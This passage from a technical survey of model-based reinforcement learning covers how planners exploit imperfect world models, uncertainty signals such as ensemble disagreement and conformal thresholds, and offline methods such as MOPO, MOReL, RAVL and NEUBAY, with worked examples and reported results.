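The theorem for open sets applies to very accurate models, but it does not give the size of the loss from a reversal. Suppose a policy has one adjustable setting, p. Its real value is 100 − (p − 5)², and its value in the model is 100 − (p − 5.01)². The model is exploitable because it assigns a higher value to 5.01 than to 5, but a planner that chooses 5.01 loses only 0.0001 in real value.

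*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses a pair of policies by more than ε on both sides, so that π is really better by more than ε and π′ is better in the model by more than ε. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, which is half the L1 error. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

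H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

This *safe horizon* follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in each policy's value by some number B. If the model reverses the order of two policies, and the gap between their values is more than ε both in the model and in the real environment, then the errors in the two values must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε.

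For ε = 1 the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest share of misplaced probability (δ) | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Largest possible reversal at a horizon of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 83 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 33 |
| 0.05% | 46 | 4.7 |
| 0.005% | 142 | 0.5 |

Making the error 100 times smaller extends the safe horizon only about tenfold. The formula is exact for a simple environment in which the agent earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a trap. One action is safe and the other leads to the trap with probability δ, but the model swaps their effects.

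Most errors are less damaging. The paper compares several pairs of transition models with three states and a horizon of 10, using policies with the same action probabilities in every state. The largest reversal was 0.66 for a pair with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for a pair with δ = 0.64, though the bound was between 8 and 9 for both. Errors matter when they change the comparison between policies, and δ does not measure whether they do.

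The safe horizon also has two weaknesses as a guide for planners. First, the planner's regret within the safe horizon can be as large as 2ε, because each value can be wrong by up to ε. The model may prefer a much worse policy by a tiny margin, which does not count as ε-exploitation. Second, δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the training data. If nothing limits the error there, δ may be 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps.

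### A policy trained inside a model of a ten-hero game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) tested long rollouts in a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. The game has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 time steps. The world model predicts the full state of every unit from the actions of all ten heroes, with hand-written rules for some details, such as when new units appear. The model first learned from 2,000 games between scripted, random and trained players. The policy controlled one team and trained only inside the model, in episodes of 1,400 steps, whereas similar methods usually predict 15 to 20 steps.

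Real games never updated the policy directly. They supplied recordings for the world model and showed which versions of the policy were best. Kieto then measured the success of selected versions in separate games against the trained opponent that comes with the software. The share of wins rose as Kieto changed the training:

| Training | Real games won, playing on the stronger side |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
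| The game's own reward, short episodes | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines training in parallel | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for gaining experience, other rewards adjusted | 33.7% |
| World model continually retrained on the policy's latest games | 53.0% |
| Policy anchored to a proven version, no penalty for dying | 70.2% |

The steps were separate experiments, so the differences between rows only roughly estimate what each change contributed. The largest increase that did not involve retraining or anchoring came mainly from halving a reward that the model overpredicted.

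Before Kieto added the anchor, training repeatedly collapsed. In two runs, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. A learning rate six times lower did not delay the collapse. During the collapses in the slower run, no measurement inside the model tracked real wins. The correlations with real wins were 0.23 for predicted reward, 0.29 for predicted experience and 0.16 for predicted deaths, compared with 0.84 for real kills and 0.82 for real deaths. Real kills and deaths both fell along with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights, which in the model let it gain experience safely and avoid the penalty for dying.

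The collapses happened even though the world model was continually retrained on new games, which made it more accurate. On data like its original training data, the first model predicted the right number of falling towers, and 71% of the falls it predicted were real. On the final policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and only 29% of those falls were real. After 200 steps, its errors in the health of heroes and towers were larger than if it had predicted no change. On the same games, the retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number of falls, 52% of them real, and its average error in a hero's position was 9.7 map cells, down from 22.8. None of the models had trained on these games.

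To find out how much the better model contributed to winning, Kieto froze both models and trained two policies in each, using the same method and starting policy. The starting policy won 53% of its real games. After 40 updates, policies trained in the first model won 49.0% and those trained in the retrained model won 58.2%. The difference is 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

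The anchor penalizes the policy when its action probabilities differ from those of the version that has done best in real games so far. A new version replaces that version only if it wins at least nine more of 300 fresh games. In a comparison with one run per variant, removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while the anchor prevented it. The run that combined both changes with retraining never collapsed, but the experiment does not show how much of the increase from 53.0% to 70.2% came from the anchor.

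Some errors remained in the final model and seem to have shaped how the policy played. Heroes died 42% as often in the model as in the real game, and the policy lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The model also predicted few stuns, and the policy rarely used them before a kill. Kieto has not yet tested whether correcting these errors would change the policy's behaviour. The policy had also played much the same way before continual retraining began.

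The 70.2% figure covers one game, one opponent and one of the two sides. The policy won no games on the other side, but neither did the opponent against itself. On the stronger side, the opponent won all 300 of its games against itself, in less than half the time. The final policy was the best of 13 that Kieto tried on the separate games, though it did almost as well on a second set. The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, so it does not show that training in a model reduces the need for real experience. Running that many trials would rarely be possible with a robot or in a factory.

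## Measuring whether a prediction lies outside the training data

During the collapses in Kieto's game, the model's predicted rewards and deaths barely tracked real wins. A planner therefore needs a separate signal of whether a prediction is trustworthy. It can compute most such signals before the robot acts and use them to reject a plan. Surprise, which compares a prediction with what happened, is available only after at least one action.

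| Signal | What it takes in | What it computes | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | The recorded inputs and a proposed one | How much uncertainty the data leave | Before acting | Depends on the assumed form of the response |
| Ensemble disagreement | The current state and a proposed action | The spread of several networks' predictions | Before acting | Misses errors that the networks share |
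| Novelty score | The predicted state | How poorly it matches recorded states | Before acting | Misses wrong predictions that look familiar |
| Surprise | A prediction and the observation that followed | The difference between them | After acting | Also reacts to chance and broken sensors |

### Posterior variance

For a linear model, the variance of the prediction error at a proposed input q is σ²qᵀV⁻¹q. The Bayesian version starts with a prior belief about the coefficients, which adds a small term to V, and the formula then gives the posterior variance.

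A *Gaussian process* does not assume a linear response. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, and a function k(q, q′), the kernel, gives the covariance between the outcomes at two inputs. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The posterior variance at q is

k(q, q) − cᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹c,

where K holds the covariances between the recorded inputs and c holds those between q and each recorded input. The first term is the variance without any data, and the second is the amount that the data remove. Far from all the recordings, c is close to zero and nearly all the original variance remains.

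The answer depends heavily on ℓ. For the two-wheeled robot, suppose the recordings determine the response exactly at right-wheel speeds of 0.9 and 1.1, and the engineer wants to predict the response at −1, where the robot turns on the spot. The prediction's standard deviation is 95% of what it would be with no data if ℓ = 1, but 3% if ℓ = 10. An engineer can estimate ℓ from the recordings, but recordings of nearly straight driving contain little information about how the response changes over a wide range of speeds.

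Neither formula contains the recorded outcomes, so once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on the inputs in the log. If the floor became slippery, the variance would stay the same even though the predictions would be wrong.

### Disagreement between networks

Early planners with learned models often used Gaussian processes, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, note that recent ones typically use ensembles of neural networks. Developers train several networks on the same data, starting each from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, training pulls all the predictions towards the recorded outcomes. Elsewhere, the predictions depend more on the random starting weights, so they tend to differ. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, measure the disagreement among K networks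 as

u = Σ‖fₖ − f̄‖²/(K − 1),

where fₖ is one network's prediction and f̄ is the average. In their driving experiments, five networks worked better than three, and adding more made little difference.

If each network predicts a distribution, the signal should not increase because of randomness that all the networks predict. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The method combines the networks' distributions into one mixture and subtracts their average entropy from the mixture's entropy. The difference is zero if all the networks predict the same bell curve, however wide, and large if they predict narrow curves in different places.

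Disagreement often ranks errors fairly well for short predictions on familiar data. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested it on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a fixed image network extracts from the next frame. In the task with the T-shaped block, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's predicted position fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a test of another robot world model, the correlation stayed at 0.58 or higher at each of five rollout depths.

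A measure's correlation with prediction error also depends on how the actions are chosen. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a rank correlation of 0.68 with errors in predicted features when a policy trained for the task chose the actions. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero. A planner's search can propose actions that differ from the task policy's as much as random ones do.

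### How an ensemble can agree and still be wrong

Each network's prediction is the true outcome plus an error b that all the networks share and an error eₖ of its own. The shared error cancels out of fₖ − f̄, so disagreement measures only the spread of the individual errors. If three networks predict that a block will slide 9.9, 10 and 10.1 centimetres but it actually slides 20, u is 0.01 even though the average error is 10 centimetres.

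Networks make the same error when they share its cause, such as the training data. For example, networks trained on the driving log without the hazard column would all predict that braking is followed by collisions. A longer log would make them agree more closely.

Khan and Šiljak produced shared errors by changing the simulated world partway through 200 rollouts. Their three networks predicted one step ahead from the three latest frames. On a slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after each push, the error in the block's position was 2.8 times as large, but disagreement between the networks fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did.

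To find the cause, the researchers replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. The networks' errors on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%, so the networks had barely used the motion that could have revealed the new friction. Using it would have done little to improve their predictions during training, because friction never varied in the training data and, on the normal floor, the block moved only while the robot was pushing it. The current frame and action were therefore nearly enough to predict the next frame.

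Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not solve this problem, because its members would still ignore the motion. They have not tested this. Their networks also received only about 5% as many training updates as the published DINO-WM model, although that model ignored the motion too.

Long rollouts can hide errors in another way. Berger and colleagues studied the type of model used in Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement among five networks was high at first but soon fell to its usual level, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. The rollouts seemed to drift back towards states that the training data covered well, whether or not the real body would have gone there. The model also overestimated rewards, perhaps because the data for those states contained mostly successful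 behaviour. In an ensemble that predicted the body's physical state directly, both the errors and the disagreement grew.

This drift does not appear everywhere. Liu and colleagues found, with a closely related model, that average disagreement rose with rollout depth on all four of their benchmarks. Khan and Šiljak also saw disagreement rise steadily over 50 steps. But errors also grow with depth, and when Khan and Šiljak pooled all the steps of their rollouts, the step number ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

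### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector checks whether a predicted state resembles the recorded ones. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added one to DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the image features of the recorded states. Such a network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly, so the novelty score is the mean squared difference between a predicted state and its reconstruction. The planner searched with the cross-entropy method and scored each plan by

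distance to the goal + w × (sum of the novelty scores along the rollout).

The world model was trained on small sets of random recordings so that it would be imperfect. In each task, a simulated robot arm had to rearrange a material to match a goal image. The results are Chamfer distances, which measure how far the material's particles are from the nearest particles in the goal arrangement, so lower is better.

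| Task | Original planner | With the best of four weights w | Range over the four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose particles | 0.391 | 0.362 | 0.362–0.422 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.014–1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 | 5.372–8.246 |

The rope and cloth results improved with every weight tested. One weight made the particle results worse, so the 7% improvement in those results may be due to chance. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and Jing and Boularias do not mention using separate scenes to choose the weight, so the best results are probably somewhat optimistic. Too large a weight can also make the planner put avoiding novelty ahead of reaching the goal.

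A detector that examines only predicted states can miss a wrong prediction that looks normal. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the training data for a simulated car left out a dangerous region. When the modelled car entered that region, the model's next image showed it in a safe place elsewhere. The image looked like many recorded ones, but the car could not have jumped there.

In a related test with the car, they trained safety monitors that treated unfamiliar predictions as unsafe. The monitor that measured familiarity from the state alone detected 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 87% for one that used the state and action together and 95% for one based on ensemble disagreement. Combining signals does not always improve results. Vakalis added a measure of data support to ensemble disagreement, and the combined score ranked errors worse than disagreement alone in settings it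 had not been fitted to.

### Surprise after acting

The simplest measure of surprise is the difference between the predicted and observed features. This difference doubled on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, while disagreement fell.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a version of surprise that accounts for expected randomness. Their model has a distribution p over the current state before each observation and a revised distribution q after it. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero if the observation leaves the distribution unchanged. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means a distance m apart, it equals m²/(2s²). An observation that moves the estimated position of a block by 3 centimetres has a surprise of 4.5 if s is 1 centimetre, but only 0.5 if s is 3 centimetres.

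High surprise can mean that a sensor is faulty or that the model is wrong, and the score alone does not show which. Zollicoffer and colleagues use surprise to find broken sensors. If noise from one camera raises the surprise, their agent ignores that camera. A variant for agents with a single sensor uses a related score to reject bad observations, and then relies on the model's predictions. This makes sense if the lens is dirty, but if the floor is unexpectedly slippery, the agent would discard correct observations and keep wrong predictions. Surprise will also sometimes be high when the model is correct but the outcome is partly random.

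A model's uncertainty can also be a better sign of failure than its prediction error. For *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) recorded a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. They trained a network on successful runs to predict a distribution over the next state. Using the width of this distribution, they identified 95% of the failures on average, compared with 88% using the prediction error and 46% using an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The test included only nine failures. They suggest that a prediction from an unfamiliar input can sometimes be right by luck, which would make the prediction error misleadingly small.

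The predicted distribution also widened when they reduced friction in the T-shaped block task, whereas disagreement fell in Khan and Šiljak's test. Their network used a longer training procedure with rollouts of up to 32 steps. The robot's policy may also have moved the slippery block into unusual positions, so the network was not necessarily detecting the friction itself.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal calibration

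To turn any of these signals into an alarm, an engineer has to choose a threshold. Conformal calibration does this with recordings that were not used for training. Seo and colleagues compute one score for each of N such trajectories, sort the scores, and use the one at position

⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 trajectories and α = 10%, this is the 18th score. A new trajectory from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore ranks above the 18th recorded score with a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

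The calculation treats each trajectory as a single example because successive steps are too similar to count separately. The old and new trajectories must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A 10% false-alarm rate needs at least nine trajectories, and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

Ward and colleagues set each threshold using only seven trajectories. They aimed to accept 85% of normal runs but accepted between 65% and 88%, depending on the signal. They attribute the difference mainly to the small sample.

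Even with a large sample, the guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar data, not the number of wrong predictions that stay below the threshold. A score unrelated to errors would have the same guarantee.

An engineer can also calibrate the size of the model's errors directly, but a planner undermines the guarantee this provides by choosing the model's inputs. In the earlier example, 100 plans are all worth 0, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 90 plans and 2 for the other ten. The model overrates a randomly chosen plan by more than 0.5 only 4% of the time, and calibration on random plans would confirm this. But it overrates the plan with the highest prediction by more than 0.5 in 99.4% of cases.

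Calibrating the threshold on the planner's own choices would be more relevant. But if the planner then rejects plans that exceed the new threshold, it will choose different plans, which may no longer resemble the calibration data.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead uses adaptive conformal inference to keep adjusting the limits while the robot operates, based on observed prediction errors. In the basic version of this method, the allowed range of errors widens after an error falls outside it and narrows slightly after one falls inside. Over many steps, the share of errors outside the range approaches the chosen rate, even if conditions change. This long-run average gives no guarantee for a particular plan that the robot has yet to try.

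### Unfamiliarity and danger

A robot's training data may contain thousands of recordings of hitting a wall and none of an empty corner. A measure of unfamiliarity can then score the empty corner higher than the collision, even though the collision is more dangerous.

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested such a signal in a simulated arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot had to reach a goal using distance readings from a laser sensor, so it could not observe the full state. At each step, the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions. It scored each sequence by its final distance from the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and an optional penalty for risk. Each collision rate below comes from 200 episodes with the same starting conditions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen collision state gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen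 safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Risk penalty | Collisions with no penalty | With weight 1 | With weight 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | Not reported |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

According to Wang, an obstacle's motion is easy to predict once the sensor has detected it, so disagreement is low near moving obstacles. Penalizing disagreement would then push the robot from open areas towards predictable but dangerous places. The measurements support this explanation only weakly. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.11 with closeness to an obstacle across all visited states, and −0.06 near moving obstacles. Overall, disagreement was therefore a poor signal of danger, but it did not tend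 to fall as the robot got closer to obstacles.

The increase from 26% to 34% (52 to 68 collisions) is also uncertain, and Wang does not report a statistical test of it. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about −1 to 17 percentage points. The episodes were paired, so an analysis that accounts for the pairing might give a narrower interval. Wang does report a clear difference between the disagreement penalty and the collision predictor at weight 5 (p < 0.0001).

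It is not clear which world model the planner used. In a separate comparison without penalties, the planner collided in 38% of episodes with an ensemble of three networks, and in 12%, 14% and 18% with three other models. None of these rates matches the 26% baseline. Planning worked about equally well with the three other models, even though their prediction errors differed by a factor of two. The ensemble had a lower prediction error than one of them but led to more collisions, so part of the problem may lie in this particular ensemble.

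The collision predictor's listed inputs are the robot's position, orientation, velocities and action, but not the positions of the obstacles, which change from episode to episode. An AUC of 0.97 is hard to explain with those inputs alone, so the description may be incomplete.

The most important limitation is that the planner's basic score did not include collisions. Only the disagreement penalty could steer the planner away from obstacles, and it contains no information about where they are. Disagreement is more useful for judging how far to trust a predicted cost, but that requires a planner that already predicts the cost of a collision. The results cover only collisions, so they do not show whether the safer planners still reached their goals. Wang limits the conclusion to partially observed tasks with abrupt costs, and the test of the penalties covers only one such task.

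Seo and colleagues used a safety filter that replaces a proposed action if the model predicts that it will lead to either a known kind of failure or a state with too much disagreement. They tested it in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. The robot failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, in 30% with a filter that considered only known failures, and in 20% with the combined filter. Compared with the known-failure filter, the combined filter made the robot run out of time more often (8% against 1%), but the share of safe successes still rose from 68% to 72%.

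Liu and colleagues used disagreement to discard unreliable rollouts while training a driving policy and to encourage exploration. Their agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for the standard DreamerV3 agent, but crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064. The car also drove 28% further, so if the measure adds up over an episode, crash intensity per metre was about the same.

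## Keeping the planner where the data support the model

A planner that can tell which predictions are doubtful still needs a rule for valuing them. It will exploit the model's errors if it treats doubtful predictions as true, but it will do little that isn't already in the log if it treats every doubtful outcome as terrible. Methods that learn from a fixed log fall between these extremes and differ mainly in how they handle predictions at the limits of the data's coverage.

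### Short rollouts from recorded states

Many of these methods build on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019. With a fixed log, the basic loop works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the log to predict the next state and reward.
2. Pick recorded states at random and, starting from each, roll out the current policy in the model for k steps.
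3. Mix the predicted transitions with recorded ones, and use them to update the policy and a value network Q(s, a). This network estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.
4. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

The restraint is in step 2. Every rollout starts from a real state, so errors can build up for only k steps, usually between 1 and 20. A task may last 1,000 steps, so the value network has to supply the rest. Its update is

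Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) the policy's action there. The network thus learns partly from its own estimates, which researchers call *bootstrapping*.

### Penalties and forbidden regions

Short rollouts alone did not work well with fixed logs. In 2020, two groups added an explicit cost for uncertainty. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

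r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the penalty's strength. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, instead sets a threshold for disagreement between the networks. If they disagree by more than the threshold, the rollout moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that state is worth −100κ.

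Suppose that pushing the block from the left has a predicted return of 60. Pushing from the right has a predicted return of 80, but ten of its steps have an uncertainty of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, MOPO scores the second plan at 80 − 5λ, so it chooses the left if λ is above 4. Assuming the left push earns its predicted 60, this choice loses 20 if the right push would have earned 80, but gains 30 if it would have earned only 30. MOReL rejects the second plan if its uncertainty threshold is 0.4 and κ is large, but scores it at 80 if the threshold is 0.6.

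According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps because it never bootstraps from values in uncertain regions. MOPO does bootstrap from such values, so it typically uses one to five steps. MOPO's original measure of uncertainty is also questionable. It comes from the spread of outcomes that the networks predict, so it can penalize an action whose outcome is random but well understood.

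### Staying close to recorded behaviour

A planner can also avoid unfamiliar predictions by limiting its choice of actions. One common way is to maximize

(predicted return) − β × (average divergence of π from the behaviour policy),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the log. The anchor in Kieto's ten-hero game works similarly, but it measures the divergence from a proven policy.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes MAC, a method that uses no penalty. MAC trains one network to imitate the actions in the log, samples 32 sequences of ten actions from that network, and executes the sequence with the highest estimated value. A second network predicts the state ten steps ahead in a single calculation, so a rollout of 100 steps needs only ten predictions.

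The number of samples controls how far the policy can depart from the log. Suppose 0.5% of the recorded sequences at some state push the block from the right. If the imitating network is accurate, the chance that at least one of 32 samples does so is 1 − 0.995³², or about 15%. The robot will therefore push from the right at most 15% of the time, even if doing so is far better. With 1,000 samples, this limit would rise to 99%, but the search would also find more of the rare sequences whose values the model overestimates.

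Park and colleagues tested removing this restriction by replacing the choice among samples with a policy trained by gradients. Success fell from 100% to 40% on one task with several household objects and from 50% to 2% on a task with two cubes.

### Planning for the worst model

Worst-case planning, the approach in Uehara and Sun's theorem, makes no direct reference to uncertainty or recorded actions. In symbols, it solves

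max over π of min over m of J(π, m),

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m, and m can be any model consistent with the log. RAMBO, a practical version from 2022, alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to raise its predicted return, and the other changes the model to lower that return while still fitting the log.

ARMOR (2023) maximizes the worst-case difference J(π, m) − J(π₀, m) over the models m, where π₀ is a reference policy such as the behaviour policy. The planner can always get a difference of zero by choosing π₀, so its policy is never worse than the reference if it solves the problem exactly and the real environment is among the models. Comparing policies with π₀ also avoids rejecting one merely because some model predicts low returns for every policy.

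### Where these methods stand

The usual test is D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. Its scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On its 12 logs of running and hopping robots, MOPO averages 70 and RAMBO 69. MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalizes disagreement about values, averages 80. VIPO, from 2025, also trains its model to be consistent with values estimated from the log, and it averages 84. EDAC, a strong method without a world model, averages 76.

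These scores probably overstate how well all the methods would perform in practice. Researchers commonly choose settings such as λ by testing the resulting policies in the real environment, which someone with only logged data cannot do.

The gap between old and new methods is much larger on longer tasks. Park and colleagues used logs of 100 million transitions from a robot moving at random, then tested whether it could reach particular goals. MAC succeeded in 99% of attempts on a puzzle with 20 buttons and 30% on a task with eight cubes, while MOPO and MOBILE scored zero on both. But every model-based method they tested, including MAC, scored zero when a simulated humanoid had to cross a giant maze, while the best method without a model reached 82%. Park and colleagues suspect that the abrupt effects of feet touching the ground are too hard to predict over many steps.

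### Why a perfect model can make the results worse

If penalties work by protecting the planner from model errors, they should become unnecessary as the model improves. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. They set the uncertainty penalties to zero, because all the networks in a perfect ensemble would agree, and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. The table averages their results over three logs per robot.

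| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | Their repair, learned model | Their repair, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

The cause is a group of states that a rollout can reach only in its last step, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states. For example, if a robot moves along a line by at most one unit per step, the log covers positions 0 to 10, and rollouts last five steps, then the robot can reach position 15 only in the last step of a rollout.

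The update for moving from 14 to 15 uses the value of position 15 as its target, but no rollout continues from 15, so training never corrects that value. Suppose the network gives it a value of 50, although no position on the line earns any reward. The value of moving from 14 to 15 then becomes 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, and the error spreads back to position 10, where the value is still about 48. The policy therefore learns to head for position 15. The error can also grow, because one network computes all the values. Raising the value at 14 tends to raise the value at 15, which raises the next target.

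Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a small two-dimensional world with known dynamics. The trained policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which affected 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. In a D4RL test with a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values would have required rewards of around 10⁸, but the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10.

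So cutting rollouts short caused some of the failures that researchers had blamed on model errors. The uncertainty penalties still helped because uncertainty is usually higher far from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. The experiment does not show that model errors are harmless, since the models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate. Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem that may dominate elsewhere.

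Their repair, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate as the target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The value networks give similar estimates for states they were trained on, but their estimates vary at edge-of-reach states, where the minimum is therefore low. RAVL averages 77 on the 12 D4RL logs, slightly below MOBILE's 80. It does not protect against model errors in states the rollouts often visit, because the value networks will then learn similar wrong values. Sims and colleagues suggest adding an uncertainty penalty in such cases.

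Longer rollouts are another remedy, because they rely less on untrained values and more on the model. The value estimate after H steps has a weight of γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 95% after five steps but 0.7% after 500.

### The case against pessimism

Pessimism can make a planner reject good actions because nobody tried them. Suppose an agent will play slot machines 100 times. The log covers only one machine, which pays out half the time. A second machine pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. A worst-case planner assumes 10%, always plays the first machine, and wins 50 times on average.

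Another agent plays the second machine five times and stays with it only if it wins at least three of those plays. This agent wins about 90 times if the machine is good and 48 times if it is bad. A pessimistic agent therefore wins about two more times than this one if the machine is bad, but about 40 fewer times if it is good.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, published in December 2025 and presented at a 2026 conference, develops this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY. It replaces the worst case with an average over plausible models:

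max over π of E_m[J(π, m)].

NEUBAY represents the plausible models with an ensemble of 100 networks. It picks one network at random for each rollout and keeps it until the rollout ends. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from early results which model it is in and adapt. It should do the same in the real environment.

NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty and no fixed limit on rollout length. It ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. The value network then estimates the remaining return, whereas MOReL would assign a very bad outcome. In most tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. These long rollouts mattered more than any other design choice. Lowering the stopping threshold from the maximum disagreement in the log to the 99th percentile cut NEUBAY's average D4RL score from 80 to 45, and lowering it to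 the 90th percentile cut the score to 23. The value estimates became far too high, as expected from the edge-of-reach problem.

The same experiments measured the price of a penalty by adding one to NEUBAY:

| Penalty strength λ | D4RL running robots (12 logs) | NeoRL running robots (9 logs) | Ant in a maze (4 logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
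| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

On D4RL, a weak penalty barely lowered the average score, while the strongest lowered it by over a quarter. The comparison somewhat favours using no penalty (λ = 0), because the other settings had been tuned without one. The effect also varied widely between logs. On one log of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

NEUBAY's results do not show that pessimism is generally worse. VIPO, which is pessimistic, has a higher average on D4RL (84 against 80) and NeoRL (73 against 65). Across the six ant mazes, NEUBAY averages 29 and the best pessimistic model-based method averages 65. NEUBAY does best where one would expect from the argument about slot machines. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 logs of poor behaviour and 5 of 7 logs of mediocre but fairly varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 logs of mediocre and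 narrow behaviour.

The policy's memory seems to explain less of this than expected from the theory. Without the memory, the average score fell from 80 to 76 on D4RL but rose from 65 to 67 on NeoRL. In the ant mazes, though, the average fell from 43 to 1.

The strongest reply to the Bayesian argument is that some experiments cannot be repeated. An agent can lose five plays on a slot machine and continue, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar movement may break something on the first attempt. The paper recommends restoring the penalty where safety is critical. Even without the penalty, its rollouts stop where the networks disagree too much, so much of the dispute is about what value to give the future beyond that point.

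### A filter that overrides dangerous actions

A robot can also keep its original policy and use a world model only to veto actions. The safety filter of Seo and colleagues gives each predicted state z a margin

m(z) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

The first term, ℓ(z), is negative if a classifier recognizes a failure. The second is negative if the ensemble's disagreement u exceeds a calibrated threshold ε, and κ is a scaling constant. The filter then learns a safety value

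V(z) = (1 − γ)m(z) + γ min{m(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum is over the available actions and z′ is the predicted next state. With γ close to 1, V(z) is roughly the lowest margin that the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe. If the margins on the safest path are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, V is about −0.3, even though nothing is wrong yet. When a proposed action leads to a value near or below zero, the filter substitutes the action that it considers safest.

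In the block-pulling task, the filter overrode 38% of the robot's actions when it counted high disagreement as a failure, compared with 7% when it considered only known failures.

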